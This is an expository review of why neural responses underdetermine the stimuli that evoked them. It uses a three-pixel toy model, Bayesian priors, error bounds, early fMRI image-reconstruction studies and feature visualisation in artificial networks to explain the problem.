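# Non-uniqueness in reconstructing stimuli from neural responses with generative priors

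## Why a neural response does not determine its stimulus

Stimulus reconstruction means inferring from a recording of neural activity what a person or animal was seeing or hearing. The stimulus is the input, in most of this work a photograph, and the response is the activity it evokes. Researchers apply much the same mathematics to artificial neural networks, where the response is the activity of the network's units. In both cases the problem usually has no unique solution, because many different images can produce the same response. A method that returns a single image therefore chooses among them using assumptions about what images usually look like, and a good part of the detail in a sharp, convincing reconstruction may come from those assumptions.

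Much of the human data comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into a grid of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and records one number for each. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) likens these numbers to local averages over space and time. *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, 2022) presents one large collection of such recordings, the Natural Scenes Dataset. It has 1.8 mm voxels and covers eight people, who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs in 30 to 40 sessions over a year.

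An encoding model predicts the neural response from the stimulus, and a decoder estimates the stimulus, or some of its features, from the response. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual structure of an encoding model for fMRI. A fixed nonlinear computation first turns the picture into a list of features, such as edges at various places or the name of the scene's category. A weighted sum of those features then gives the predicted activity of a voxel, with the weights fitted separately for each voxel.

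### Three pixels and two voxels

A very small case contains most of the difficulty. Take an image of three pixels in a row, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Two voxels respond to it. The first adds up the left and middle pixels, and the second adds up the middle and right pixels:

r₁ = x₁ + x₂
r₂ = x₂ + x₃

This is an encoding model, and in this example we assume it is exactly right. Suppose the measured response is (1, 1). The image (0, 1, 0), a white pixel between two black ones, produces this response. So do its negative, (1, 0, 1), and the uniform grey (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). In general, if the middle pixel has brightness s, both outer pixels must have brightness 1 − s, and every image (1 − s, s, 1 − s) produces the response (1, 1). The set of all stimuli that produce a given response is called a level set. Here it is a line segment from the white-centred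 image to its negative.

*Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of ambiguity to limited data, noise, and the loss of information during measurement.

In the example, the data are limited to two measurements for three unknowns. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) states that a linear measurement with fewer outputs than unknowns always has a null space, meaning at least one direction in which the image can change while the measurement stays the same. For the two voxels, that direction is (1, −1, 1), which brightens the outer pixels and darkens the middle one by an equal amount. Real scans have a similar shortage of measurements. A colour photograph of 400 by 400 pixels consists of 480,000 numbers. That many 1.8 mm voxels would fill about 2.8 litres, roughly twice the volume of a human brain, and only part of the brain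 responds to pictures.

Measuring more voxels does not necessarily help, because the system may have already discarded the difference between two stimuli, which is called invariance. Suppose the example has a third voxel that responds to the contrast between the left and middle pixels, regardless of which is brighter, so that r₃ = |x₁ − x₂|. There are now as many measurements as pixels, and a response of (1, 1, 1) rules out the greys, but it still fits both (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Visual cortex plausibly contains something similar. One encoding model that Naselaris and colleagues review uses detectors for small striped patches whose output does not depend on exactly where the light and dark stripes fall. This invariance is not a defect because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out, a chain of processing stages that merely copied its input would have little purpose, and part of what the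 stages do is discard information that behaviour does not need. Physically different stimuli that a given system treats as the same are called metamers.

Noise is the remaining cause. When an experimenter presents one picture many times, the response differs a little on every trial. Naselaris and colleagues describe these responses as a cloud of points around the most likely response, and attribute the scatter to the scanner's electronics, breathing, and changes in arousal and attention. Suppose each of the two voxels has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The images (0, 1, 0) and (0.1, 1, 0) have true responses of (1, 1) and (1.1, 1), so one trial cannot reliably tell them apart. Averaging a hundred repetitions reduces the error to 0.01, enough to separate them easily, but no number of repetitions will separate (0, 1, 0) from (1, 0, 1), because their true responses are the same.

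### Bayes' rule and the prior

A decoder that has to return one picture needs some further ground for its choice. Bayes' rule gives the standard way of supplying it. For a stimulus x and a measured response r,

p(x | r) ∝ p(r | x) × p(x)

The last factor, p(x), is the prior, the probability of each stimulus before anyone looks at the response. The factor p(r | x) is the likelihood, the probability of this response if x was the stimulus. An encoding model and a description of the noise together provide it. The product of the prior and the likelihood, scaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the posterior, the probability of each stimulus given the response. Naselaris and colleagues stress that the prior is independent of brain activity. It describes which images are likely to occur, and it may be a formula, a library of photographs or a diffusion model, which is an image generator that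 starts from noise and removes it step by step. A prior that can supply whole candidate images is called a generative prior.

If the noise is negligible, two simple priors give different reconstructions from the response (1, 1). A Gaussian prior centred on zero favours small pixel values, so the most probable image on the line segment is the one with the smallest sum of squares, 2(1 − s)² + s². The minimum is at s = 2/3, which gives (1/3, 2/3, 1/3), a blurred bright patch. A Laplacian prior favours images with few bright pixels, and the most probable image minimises the sum of the brightnesses, 2(1 − s) + s. The minimum is at s = 1, which gives (0, 1, 0), a single white dot. Both images fit the response exactly, but the stimulus may have been (1, 0, 1), which fits equally well and has a dark middle pixel.

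These reconstructions are most probable images, also called maximum a posteriori estimates. One can instead draw a posterior sample, an image chosen at random with the probabilities that the posterior assigns. Under the Gaussian prior, one draw might be (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and the next (0.8, 0.2, 0.8). Chang and colleagues explain that samples are preferable because a collection of them shows the spread of the posterior, while a single best estimate does not. But the spread also depends on the prior. If a prior gives the image (1, 0, 1) no probability, no sample will look like it, so a hundred samples may agree with one another because the prior ruled out the alternatives.

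The example also permits a sharper statement about what a measurement can do. Let a and b be two stimuli for which the encoding model predicts the same response, and suppose that the noise depends on the stimulus only through that prediction. Then p(r | a) = p(r | b) for every possible r. Writing out Bayes' rule for both stimuli and dividing gives

p(a | r) / p(b | r) = [p(r | a) / p(r | b)] × [p(a) / p(b)] = p(a) / p(b)

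The scan does not change the odds between a and b, whatever the scanner records. Under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel, the white dot has about 1.6 times the probability density of its negative. Under a Laplacian prior of unit scale, the ratio is about 2.7. More trials do not change either ratio, so if a decoder rates the dot as much more probable than its negative, the difference comes entirely from the prior.

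The calculation uses the *predicted* responses to a and b. If the real voxels respond differently to a and b but the encoding model misses this, the recording contains information that the calculation does not use, and a better encoding model could shift the odds. Adding voxels that are sensitive to the difference could also shift them.

Using a prior is still legitimate. If an experimenter only displays images with a single white pixel, then (1, 1) does identify (0, 1, 0), and it is right to build that knowledge into the decoder. However, Kriegeskorte and Douglas observe that with a complicated prior, a good-looking reconstruction no longer indicates that the brain region encodes all the detail in the picture. Later work on brain decoders uses the term "spurious reconstructions" for convincing pictures whose detail comes from the prior, or from a recognised category, rather than from the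 response.

### A lower limit on the error

Since the choice of prior is open, one might hope that a good enough decoder would find a way round the problem. A short proof rules this out. Let a and b be two stimuli that share a response, and let z be the image that some decoder returns for that response. The decoder has only the response to go on, so it returns the same z whichever of the two was the stimulus. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from a to b is no longer than the detour through z:

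‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a − z‖ + ‖z − b‖

The two terms on the right are the decoder's errors in the two cases. If both were less than half of ‖a − b‖, their sum would be less than ‖a − b‖, which would contradict the inequality. So at least one of the errors is at least half of ‖a − b‖. The proof uses no property of the decoder, so it applies equally to a formula, a trained network and a diffusion model.

The white dot and its negative differ by 1 in each of three pixels, so the distance between them is √3, or about 1.73. Every decoder must err by at least half that distance, about 0.87, on at least one of them. The table compares three possible outputs.

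| Output for the response (1, 1) | Error if the stimulus was (0, 1, 0) | Error if the stimulus was (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0), few bright pixels | 0 | 1.73 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 1/3), small values | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), middle of the level set | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Uniform grey has the smallest worst-case error of any possible output, and it is also the least informative picture to look at.

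Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023), in *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*, prove the general version, which covers nonlinear measurements, noise and decoders that return several images at once. In place of the level set they use the feasible set, which contains every stimulus under consideration that could have produced the measurement given some admissible noise. The kernel size is the greatest distance between two stimuli in the same feasible set, taken over all feasible sets. The smallest achievable worst-case error is between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. An optimal decoder returns the centre of the feasible set, which is the point whose greatest distance to any member is as small as possible. The paper credits earlier work with similar bounds, obtained under other names and somewhat different assumptions.

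Worst-case error can be too pessimistic a measure, so Gottschling and colleagues also bound the average error. They consider the mean distance between two stimuli drawn independently from those that could have produced the same response. The best achievable average error is between half that distance and the full distance. If all images with brightness between 0 and 1 are equally likely, two random points on the segment for (1, 1) are on average 0.58 apart, so the best average error is between 0.29 and 0.58. Always returning the midpoint achieves 0.43. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) turns the average bound into a procedure that can be run on a dataset.

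### How large an invented detail can be

The same mathematics applies to details that a decoder invents. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study scanners and satellites rather than brains, but the problem has the same structure. They say a decoder hallucinates a detail when the true image is x and the decoder returns a realistic-looking image equal to x plus that detail. They call a decoder consistent if putting its output back through the measuring process reproduces the measurement to within the noise.

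Consistency only weakly protects against hallucination. A consistent decoder can hallucinate only details that change the measurement by at most twice the noise level, but those details may be large in the image. Their size can reach the diameter of the feasible set, which is the distance between its two most distant members. Suppose a decoder returns realistic, consistent images, and nearly the same one each time for a given measurement. It must then hallucinate for some true image in the feasible set, at a size up to about half the diameter. The same holds for a decoder whose output hardly changes under noise. For the response (1, 1), half the diameter is 0.87 and the diameter is 1.73. A decoder that always returns the white dot hallucinates at a size of 1.73 whenever the stimulus was the negative. Requiring realism increases the risk here. If only pure black and white pixels count as realistic,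 the decoder cannot return grey and must risk the full 1.73.

Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter by searching a collection of images. For a given measurement, their algorithm keeps every image whose own measurement matches it to within the noise level, then reports the largest distance between any two of the images kept. The estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the collection grows, provided that the sampling reaches every part of the set of realistic images. Half the estimate is therefore a safe lower limit on the worst-case error, but the full estimate is not a safe upper limit because a more distant image may be missing from the collection.

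They tried this on three problems:

- **Handwritten digits.** They shrank images of 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained networks to restore them. Without noise the network made no visible mistakes on the first 100 test images, although it had 144 numbers from which to recover 784. No two digits in the collection have exactly the same small version, so within that collection the ambiguity disappears. With noise it came back, and hallucinations became more frequent as the noise increased. One network turned a 4 into a 9.
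- **Brain anatomy.** The task was to restore magnetic resonance images from scans with eightfold undersampling. Among more than 16,500 slices the search found no two with measurements similar enough to count as the same. The researchers instead built pairs by hand, pasting in only the part of a detail that the scan cannot register. They could add or remove blood vessels, or add a cyst, and the network's reconstruction did not show the change. A larger mass left a visible trace in the measurement, and its invisible part alone looked quite different from the original.
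- **Satellite photographs.** Here they cut the images into more than 160,000 small patches, which made matches common. The worst-case errors of a diffusion model lay close to the lower limit, apparently because it produced patches near the middle of the feasible set and avoided sharp ones.

The digits are perhaps the most instructive test for brain decoding, because they show that a prior can make up for missing measurements if it narrows the possible stimuli enough, until noise blurs the distinctions it relies on. Applying the method to brains would not be simple. The measuring process in all three tests was linear and known, whereas an encoding model of the brain is an estimate and usually nonlinear, which rules out the pasting technique. The search needs only pairs of images and measurements, which fMRI datasets provide. But with some 10,000 photographs per person, it might well fail as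 it did for the anatomical slices, because no two pictures have matching responses. The results also depend on how one measures the distance between images, and Iagaru and colleagues leave it to experts in each field to decide which differences matter.

### What was on the screen, and what a unit responds to

The question so far has been which picture was on the screen when the voxels produced a particular response. Neuroscientists often want to know instead what a voxel, a neuron or a network unit responds to in general. One of these questions can be fully answered while the other remains open. In the three-pixel example, we know exactly how the voxels respond to any picture. The first voxel, for instance, adds the left and middle pixels and ignores the right one. But the stimulus behind the response (1, 1) is still uncertain.

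Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine the reverse case, with a decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should work on activity from the retina, early visual cortex or regions that deal with object categories, because two different images evoke different patterns in all of them. The decoder identifies which photograph was shown but reveals almost nothing about how any of these regions represents cats.

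Naselaris and colleagues prefer encoding models for the general question of what a region represents. An encoding model that predicts all of a region's activity, apart from the noise, leaves nothing to explain. A decoder that recovers one set of features perfectly might recover another set just as well, and there is no limit to the number of sets to try. Naselaris and colleagues conclude that the features in the best encoding model form a complete list of what the region represents. If Kriegeskorte and Douglas are right about what they call the feature fallacy, this conclusion goes too far. One can describe the first voxel with the features x₁ and x₂, each with a weight of 1, or with the features x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and 0. Both descriptions give the same predictions for every image. Accurate prediction therefore establishes how the response depends on the stimulus, but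 does not determine which features to use to describe that dependence.

Non-uniqueness also affects attempts to show what a voxel responds to in general as a picture. Feature visualisation, a technique from research on artificial networks, synthesises an input that strongly activates a chosen unit. For the first voxel, the highest possible response is 2, and the images (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1/2) and (1, 1, 1) all produce it. A method that displays one of them as the voxel's preferred image must choose a value for the right-hand pixel, but the voxel's response provides no basis for the choice.

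## First reconstructions with encoding models and image priors, 2008–2011

Before anyone reconstructed photographs from brain scans, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) solved an easier problem, called identification, in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*. In identification, the decoder receives a brain response and picks the image the person saw from a list. In reconstruction, it has to produce the image without a list to choose from.

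### Picking a photograph from a list

Two of the paper's authors served as participants. In the scanner, they viewed greyscale photographs of animals, buildings, food, people and landscapes for one second each. The researchers recorded responses from V1, V2 and V3, which are early stages of visual processing in the cortex. They used responses to 1,750 photographs to fit an encoding model for each voxel, and kept another 120 photographs, each shown 13 times, for the test.

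The encoding model describes a picture in terms of Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards their edges. The wavelets come in five sizes and eight orientations and cover the part of the picture that affects the voxel, known as its receptive field. At each position, size and orientation, the model compares the picture with two wavelets whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the two comparisons give the numbers a and b, the model computes

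√(a² + b²)

This quantity, the contrast energy, measures how strongly the picture contains stripes of that kind, regardless of exactly where the light and dark stripes fall. The voxel's predicted response is a weighted sum of all the contrast energies plus a constant.

Each voxel's model has 2,730 weights, but only 1,750 photographs were available to fit them, so the weights are not unique either. Kay and colleagues started all the weights at zero, adjusted them step by step, and stopped when predictions for a held-out fifth of the responses no longer improved. This procedure favours small weights, much as an image prior favours some pictures over others.

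For the test, they predicted the response of 500 well-modelled voxels to every photograph on the list, then chose the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated best with the measured one. With 120 photographs, guessing would be right 0.8% of the time.

| Test | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| 120 photographs, average of 13 presentations | 92% correct | 72% correct |
| 120 photographs, single presentation | 51% correct | 32% correct |
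| Estimated list length at which accuracy falls to 10%, averaged presentations | about 200 billion | about 20 million |

Accuracy fell slowly as the list grew, and for the first participant it was still 82% with 1,000 photographs. The figures in the last row are extrapolated from the distribution of correlations between each measured response and the predictions for 999 other photographs. They assume that a longer list would contain more photographs of the same general sort. A list of similar photographs would be much harder, since most of the errors were confusions between photographs that looked alike.

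The map-like layout of early visual cortex, where neighbouring voxels respond to neighbouring parts of the picture, explains only part of the success. Kay and colleagues tested a simpler model that used only the position and size of each receptive field. Averaged over the two participants, its accuracy would fall to 10% with a list of about 130,000 photographs, while the full model would reach that level with about 3 billion. The voxels therefore carry usable information about the orientation and width of stripes as well as their location, with width contributing more than orientation.

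These results are impressive, but they are limited evidence about reconstruction, because identifying an image from a list takes far less information than reconstructing it. Choosing one photograph from 120 requires about 7 bits, and choosing one from 200 billion requires about 38. Writing out a picture of 500 by 500 pixels with 256 shades of grey takes 2 million bits. Many of those bits are predictable because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but the gap is still enormous. Identification can work even when a level set contains a vast number of images, as long as the list rarely includes two of them.

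Because of its equation for contrast energy, the model predicts exactly the same response to a photograph and to its negative, in every voxel. The model first subtracts the average luminance, so reversing light and dark changes the sign of every pixel value. Both a and b then change sign, but a² + b² stays the same. If the list had contained the 120 photographs and their 120 negatives, each photograph would have tied with its own negative, and breaking the ties at random would have cut the first participant's score from 92% to 46%. Real voxels may well respond differently to a photograph and its negative. Later encoding models improved on the hand-designed wavelets without removing this kind of ambiguity. *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity in Response to Natural Images* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014) used features learned from unlabelled pictures, and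 these were also invariant.

In Bayesian terms, the list is a prior that gives each of the 120 photographs equal probability and every other image zero. The prior was correct here because the experimenters had chosen the photographs.

The encoding model matters because it can score a photograph that nobody has viewed in the scanner. Kay and colleagues also tried a method without an encoding model. For each test response, they found the most similar of the 1,750 responses used for fitting, then picked the test photograph that looked most like the photograph that had evoked that response. The best version of this method identified about 5% of the photographs.

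### Ten-by-ten patterns without an image prior

Miyawaki, Uchida and colleagues (2008) used much simpler images in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity using a Combination of Multiscale Local Image Decoders*, so they did not need a list. Each image was a grid of 10 by 10 patches, each either a flickering checkerboard or blank, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Two participants viewed 440 random patterns once each, followed by a set of letters and geometric shapes.

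This method works directly from response to image. It uses small decoders that each estimate the contrast of one part of the grid from a weighted sum of voxel activity in V1 and V2. Some cover a single patch, others a pair of neighbouring patches or a two-by-two block, and they overlap so that there are 361 in all. The reconstruction adds up their outputs:

Î(x | r) = Σₘ λₘ Cₘ(r) φₘ(x)

Here φₘ(x) is the shape of the area that decoder m covers, Cₘ(r) is the contrast it estimates from the response r, and λₘ is a weight that reflects how useful the decoder is. The weights are necessary because the areas overlap.

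A few hundred training patterns were enough because each patch could be decoded separately. Each patch was on in about half of the 440 random patterns, so its decoder had about 220 examples of each state, and every scan provided an example for all 100 patches. This only works if the patches affect the response more or less independently. Miyawaki and colleagues cite earlier fMRI studies in which the response to several patches was roughly the sum of the responses to each one alone. Measurements were also plentiful. Kay and colleagues counted about 3,500 voxels in V1 and V2 of each participant. Miyawaki and colleagues used larger voxels but would still have had far more than one per patch.

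The patches were also fairly large, at a little over one degree of visual angle. Towards the edge of the grid, where receptive fields are wider, a single voxel covered more than one patch and the accuracy of the single-patch decoders approached chance. There the reconstruction relied more on the larger blocks, so it became coarser.

For the letters and shapes, the correlation between the true image and the reconstruction averaged 0.68 in one participant and 0.62 in the other, using single presentations of 12 seconds. This result is convincing because the training set consisted of random patterns, which contain no information about what letters look like. When a recognisable letter appeared in the output, its shape must have come from the response. The method still makes one strong assumption, that the image is a grid of 10 by 10 patches, which was true in this experiment.

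Miyawaki and colleagues also tested whether each reconstruction of a random pattern was closer to the true pattern than to other random ones. This was true far more often than expected by chance, even with 10 million candidates. But the test is easier than it sounds. Two random patterns differ in about 50 of their 100 patches, and even the closest of 10 million random candidates will differ from the true pattern in about 24. A black-and-white reconstruction with 11 wrong patches would therefore be closer to the true pattern than to any other candidate.

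Photographs do not break up in this way because they have many pixels within each voxel's receptive field, and the voxel's response depends on contrast energy rather than the brightness of any one pixel. An earlier study reconstructed films from neurons in the cat's lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, by treating each pixel's brightness as a weighted sum of neural activity. Kay and colleagues point out that this method requires a linear relation to brightness, which fMRI signals lack. Reconstructing photographs therefore requires another source for the missing detail.

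### A photograph library as the prior

Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, reanalysed the scans from Kay's experiment, which used 1,750 photographs for fitting and 120 for testing. They added a second kind of encoding model and a choice of explicit priors.

The first encoding model is structural and uses Gabor wavelets, as before. The second is semantic and uses only the category of the scene. According to the 2011 review by Naselaris and colleagues, the two predicted voxel activity about equally well, but the structural model did so in early visual areas and the semantic model in higher visual areas, further forward in the brain.

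Gallant, Naselaris and colleagues (2016), in *Apparatus and Method for Decoding Sensory and Cognitive Information from Brain Activity*, a patent by four members of the same group, give the details of such a semantic model. Human observers assign each photograph to one of 28 scene categories. The model then assumes that a voxel has a small number of hidden states. Each state has its own average response and spread, and is more likely for some categories than for others. For a given category c, the probability of a response r is a sum over these states:

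p(r | c) = Σₖ p(r | state k) × p(state k | c)

This formula depends only on the scene's category, so two photographs of different beaches get the same prediction. The semantic model's level sets are therefore whole categories of scene. The model can help rule out a city street, but any information that distinguishes one beach from another must come from the structural model or the prior.

The two models and the prior combine through Bayes' rule. If the noise in the two groups of voxels is independent, then for a photograph s

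p(s | r) ∝ p(r_early | s) × p(r_anterior | s) × p(s)

Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues compared three priors. A flat prior treats all images as equally probable. A sparse Gabor prior favours images that a few wavelets can describe. The natural image prior is a large library of photographs, and any image outside it has a probability of zero. They tried the structural model with each prior, and then used the structural and semantic models together, with the photograph library as the prior.

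Using a library turns reconstruction back into identification, except that the true image is not on the list. The encoding model predicts the response r̂(s) to each photograph, and the prediction's distance from the measured response gives the score:

p(r | s) ∝ exp{−½ (r − r̂(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − r̂(s))}

The matrix Σ describes the noise. Dividing by it gives less weight to unreliable voxels and accounts for errors that several voxels share. The scheme remained in use for years. For example, *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* (2023) scores the images in a large set with a similar formula and averages the best matches.

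The structural model alone was not enough for a faithful picture, because two photographs can have similar edges in similar places but show quite different things. With both models and the library, the reconstructions accurately reflected the layout of the original photograph and the category of its objects. *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* also reports that prior information substantially affected the quality of the reconstructions. Comparisons that keep the encoding model fixed and change only the prior isolate the effect of p(s), because the brain data and the likelihood stay the same.

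The three-pixel example shows how large such a difference can be. Suppose the stimulus is (0, 1, 0), the measured response is (1, 1), and the noise in each voxel has a standard deviation of 0.1. The library contains four pictures, none of which is the stimulus.

| Library picture | Predicted response | Likelihood relative to a perfect fit | Posterior probability | Posterior probability if the first picture is missing |
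|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | (1.0, 1.0) | 1 | 0.45 | – |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.8) | (1.1, 1.0) | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | (1.0, 1.1) | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.007 | less than 0.01 | about 0.01 |

With the full library, the reconstruction is the first picture, which is close to the stimulus. If the first picture is removed, the second and third tie for the best fit, even though the second is nearly the negative of the stimulus. The second picture's predicted response is within one standard deviation of the measurement in both voxels, so the experimenter could not tell from the fit that it is a poor reconstruction. The last picture resembles the stimulus more closely than the second or third does, but it is not chosen because its predicted response is too low.

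A library of ordinary photographs also resolves the ambiguity between a photograph and its negative. The structural model cannot tell them apart, but the library contains very few negatives, so the reconstruction will have the usual arrangement of light and dark. This polarity comes from the library, and it is usually correct because people in these experiments view ordinary photographs. If an experimenter included a negative in the test, the decoder would most likely return something that looked like the normal photograph. It would also return a realistic photograph for a response that was only noise.

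### Film clips and blurred averages

Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues extended the approach to films in *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies* (2011). The main obstacle was that fMRI measures blood oxygen, which takes several seconds to rise and fall after the picture changes. By then the film may have moved on to another scene.

Their answer was an encoding model that handles the fast changes in the film and the slow changes in the blood separately. The patent sets out how this motion-energy model works. Its wavelets extend over time as well as space, so each one responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation moving in a particular direction at a particular speed. As with still pictures, the model squares and adds the outputs of paired wavelets. It then takes a logarithm, which keeps very strong signals from dominating, and reduces the result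 to the sampling rate of the scanner. To allow for the delay in the blood, each feature gets a separate weight for each of several time lags:

r̂(t) = Σₖ hₖᵀ f(s(t − k))

Here f(s(t − k)) is the list of motion energies in the film k time steps earlier, and hₖ contains the weights for that lag. The weights for each voxel come from ridge regression, a form of linear fitting that penalises large weights.

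The prior was a sampled library of film clips. For each stretch of brain activity, the decoder scored every clip by how well its predicted response matched the measured one. It then averaged the best-scoring clips, frame by frame, into a single blurred film. Gallant Lab, which ran the study, calls the results approximate reconstructions.

Averaging reduces the expected squared error of a reconstruction. If the prior is correct, the posterior mean, which is the average of all candidate clips weighted by their probability, has an expected squared error equal to the posterior variance summed over all pixels. A single sharp clip drawn from the posterior may look more convincing than the blurred average, but its expected squared error is twice as large, because the clip and the true stimulus each vary independently around the mean. Averaging only the top clips, with equal weights, approximates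 the posterior mean.

The blur contains information about the posterior. The average stays fairly sharp where the best clips agree, for instance on a bright shape at the left of the frame, and becomes grey where they disagree. It therefore shows uncertainty better than the single best clip, which would look equally sharp everywhere, but it is only a rough guide. Averaging a fixed number of clips produces some blur even if the top-ranked clip is exactly right. And if most clips in the library have a person in the middle of the frame, the average will tend to have one too, regardless of the brain activity.

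The average depends on the contents of the library as much as the best match does. In the three-pixel example, weighting the four pictures by their posterior probabilities gives (0.43, 0.60, 0.43), a faint bright patch in the middle. Without the first picture, the average is (0.70, 0.35, 0.70), which is dark in the middle. Both averages fit the measured response to within the noise.

When voxels respond nonlinearly, the average of several stimuli that fit a response may not fit it at all. In the three-pixel example, the white dot and its negative both produce a response of 1 in the contrast voxel, but their average, uniform grey, produces 0. Motion energy can be lost in the same way, because moving stripes in two clips can cancel when the clips are averaged. A blurred film is therefore best understood as a summary of many candidates, and it may not be a film that could have produced the recorded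 activity.

The library can also supply the colour in a reconstruction. The patent describes an optional step that saves computation by discarding colour before computing motion energy. A model that does this gives the same score to two clips that differ only in colour, so any colour in the average comes from the clips. That colour can still be right, because certain layouts in real films often occur with certain colours, such as a smooth area at the top of the frame with blue.

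### What a finite library can never return

If a decoder returns the best match from a library, its error is at least the distance from the stimulus to the nearest item, however good the scan and the encoding model are. Averaging several matches lets it return new images, but only blends of items in the library. A detail that no item contains, such as a particular stranger's face, can appear in the output only by accident.

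Enlarging the library improves the closest match only slowly. If images vary in d independent ways, halving the typical distance to the nearest one takes about 2ᵈ times as many images, which is about a million times as many when d is 20. Miyawaki's patterns vary in 100 ways, and the best match in a library of 10 million random patterns would still have about 24 wrong patches. The local decoders don't have this limit because they can assemble any of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns from its parts.

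For photographs, one way around the limit is to use a prior defined by a formula, which assigns some probability to every image. *Gaussian mixture models and semantic gating improve reconstructions from human brain activity* (2015) notes that this kind of direct Bayesian calculation had been more accurate than choosing from a fixed set on its authors' own data, which were handwritten characters. But characters vary much less than natural scenes, and simple formulas describe scenes poorly. The patent also mentions taking the candidates from a generative computational model, and *Second Sight* (2023) later took this approach, scoring candidates drawn from a diffusion model.

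## Synthesising images for units of artificial networks, 2009–2017

Researchers know every weight in an artificial network, so, unlike with brain data, the encoding model is exact and the responses have no noise. They can also calculate how a unit's activation would change if any pixel became slightly brighter, which lets them build an image step by step, without a library of candidates. But many different images still produce the same activation, so the method needs a way to select one.

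Most of the networks in this work are classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each made of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer below and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The last layer has one unit for each category.

### Climbing the gradient

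Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation, the basic method of feature visualisation. For a unit with activation a(x), they look for

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a limit on it, one could raise the activation of many units just by increasing the contrast. The search has four steps:

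1. Start with an image of random pixels.
2. Calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the image to the fixed norm, and repeat until the activation stops rising.

Training a network involves the same kind of gradient calculation, called backpropagation, but adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone.

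For a first-layer unit, the synthesised image is the unit's pattern of weights. In higher layers the activation may have several peaks, and the search could end on any of them. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, in networks trained on handwritten digits or on photographic patches of 12 by 12 pixels. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20 by 20 patches the patterns no longer agreed, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because the images were simple.

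Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to an ImageNet classifier and replaced the fixed norm with a penalty, λ‖x‖². Most later versions have the same general form:

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

The penalty R(x) is large for images that the researcher considers unlikely. Simonyan and colleagues maximised a category's raw score rather than the probability that the classifier calculates from all the scores, because the probability can also rise when other categories' scores fall. However, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably produce an image that also activates the unit for "impala", a similar antelope, so the image may not show what is distinctive about either unit.

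The same survey relates the penalty to Bayes' rule. If p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to category y, each step of the search can take the form

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

The first gradient raises the classifier's confidence, and the second makes the image more probable under the prior. A penalty of λ‖x‖² corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and no penalty to a flat one. Most of the methods omit the noise, so they return a peak of the posterior rather than a sample from it.

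### Why an unpenalised search returns noise

With no penalty, or only a weak one, the search usually finds an image that activates the unit strongly but that people cannot recognise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient until the classifier was 99.99% confident of the chosen category, but people could not recognise most of the resulting images.

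Their main explanation is that a classifier learns boundaries between categories, not which images are likely to occur. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs.

The number of pixels makes this worse. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 numbers. Suppose that small changes to these numbers change a unit's activation by their weighted sum, with weights of equal size. If each number changes slightly in the direction that raises the activation, the effects add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical total is smaller by a factor of √154,587, or about 393. A faint pattern that follows the gradient can therefore have a large effect even though ordinary noise of the same strength has almost none.

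It is less clear why the patterns are so fine-grained, and neither of the following explanations is settled. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found that first-layer units tuned to broad stripes had average activations about 17 times as high as units tuned to fine stripes. The next layer may need larger weights on the fine-stripe units to use them, which would amplify fine detail in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attribute an important part of the problem to layers that skip or pool positions, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

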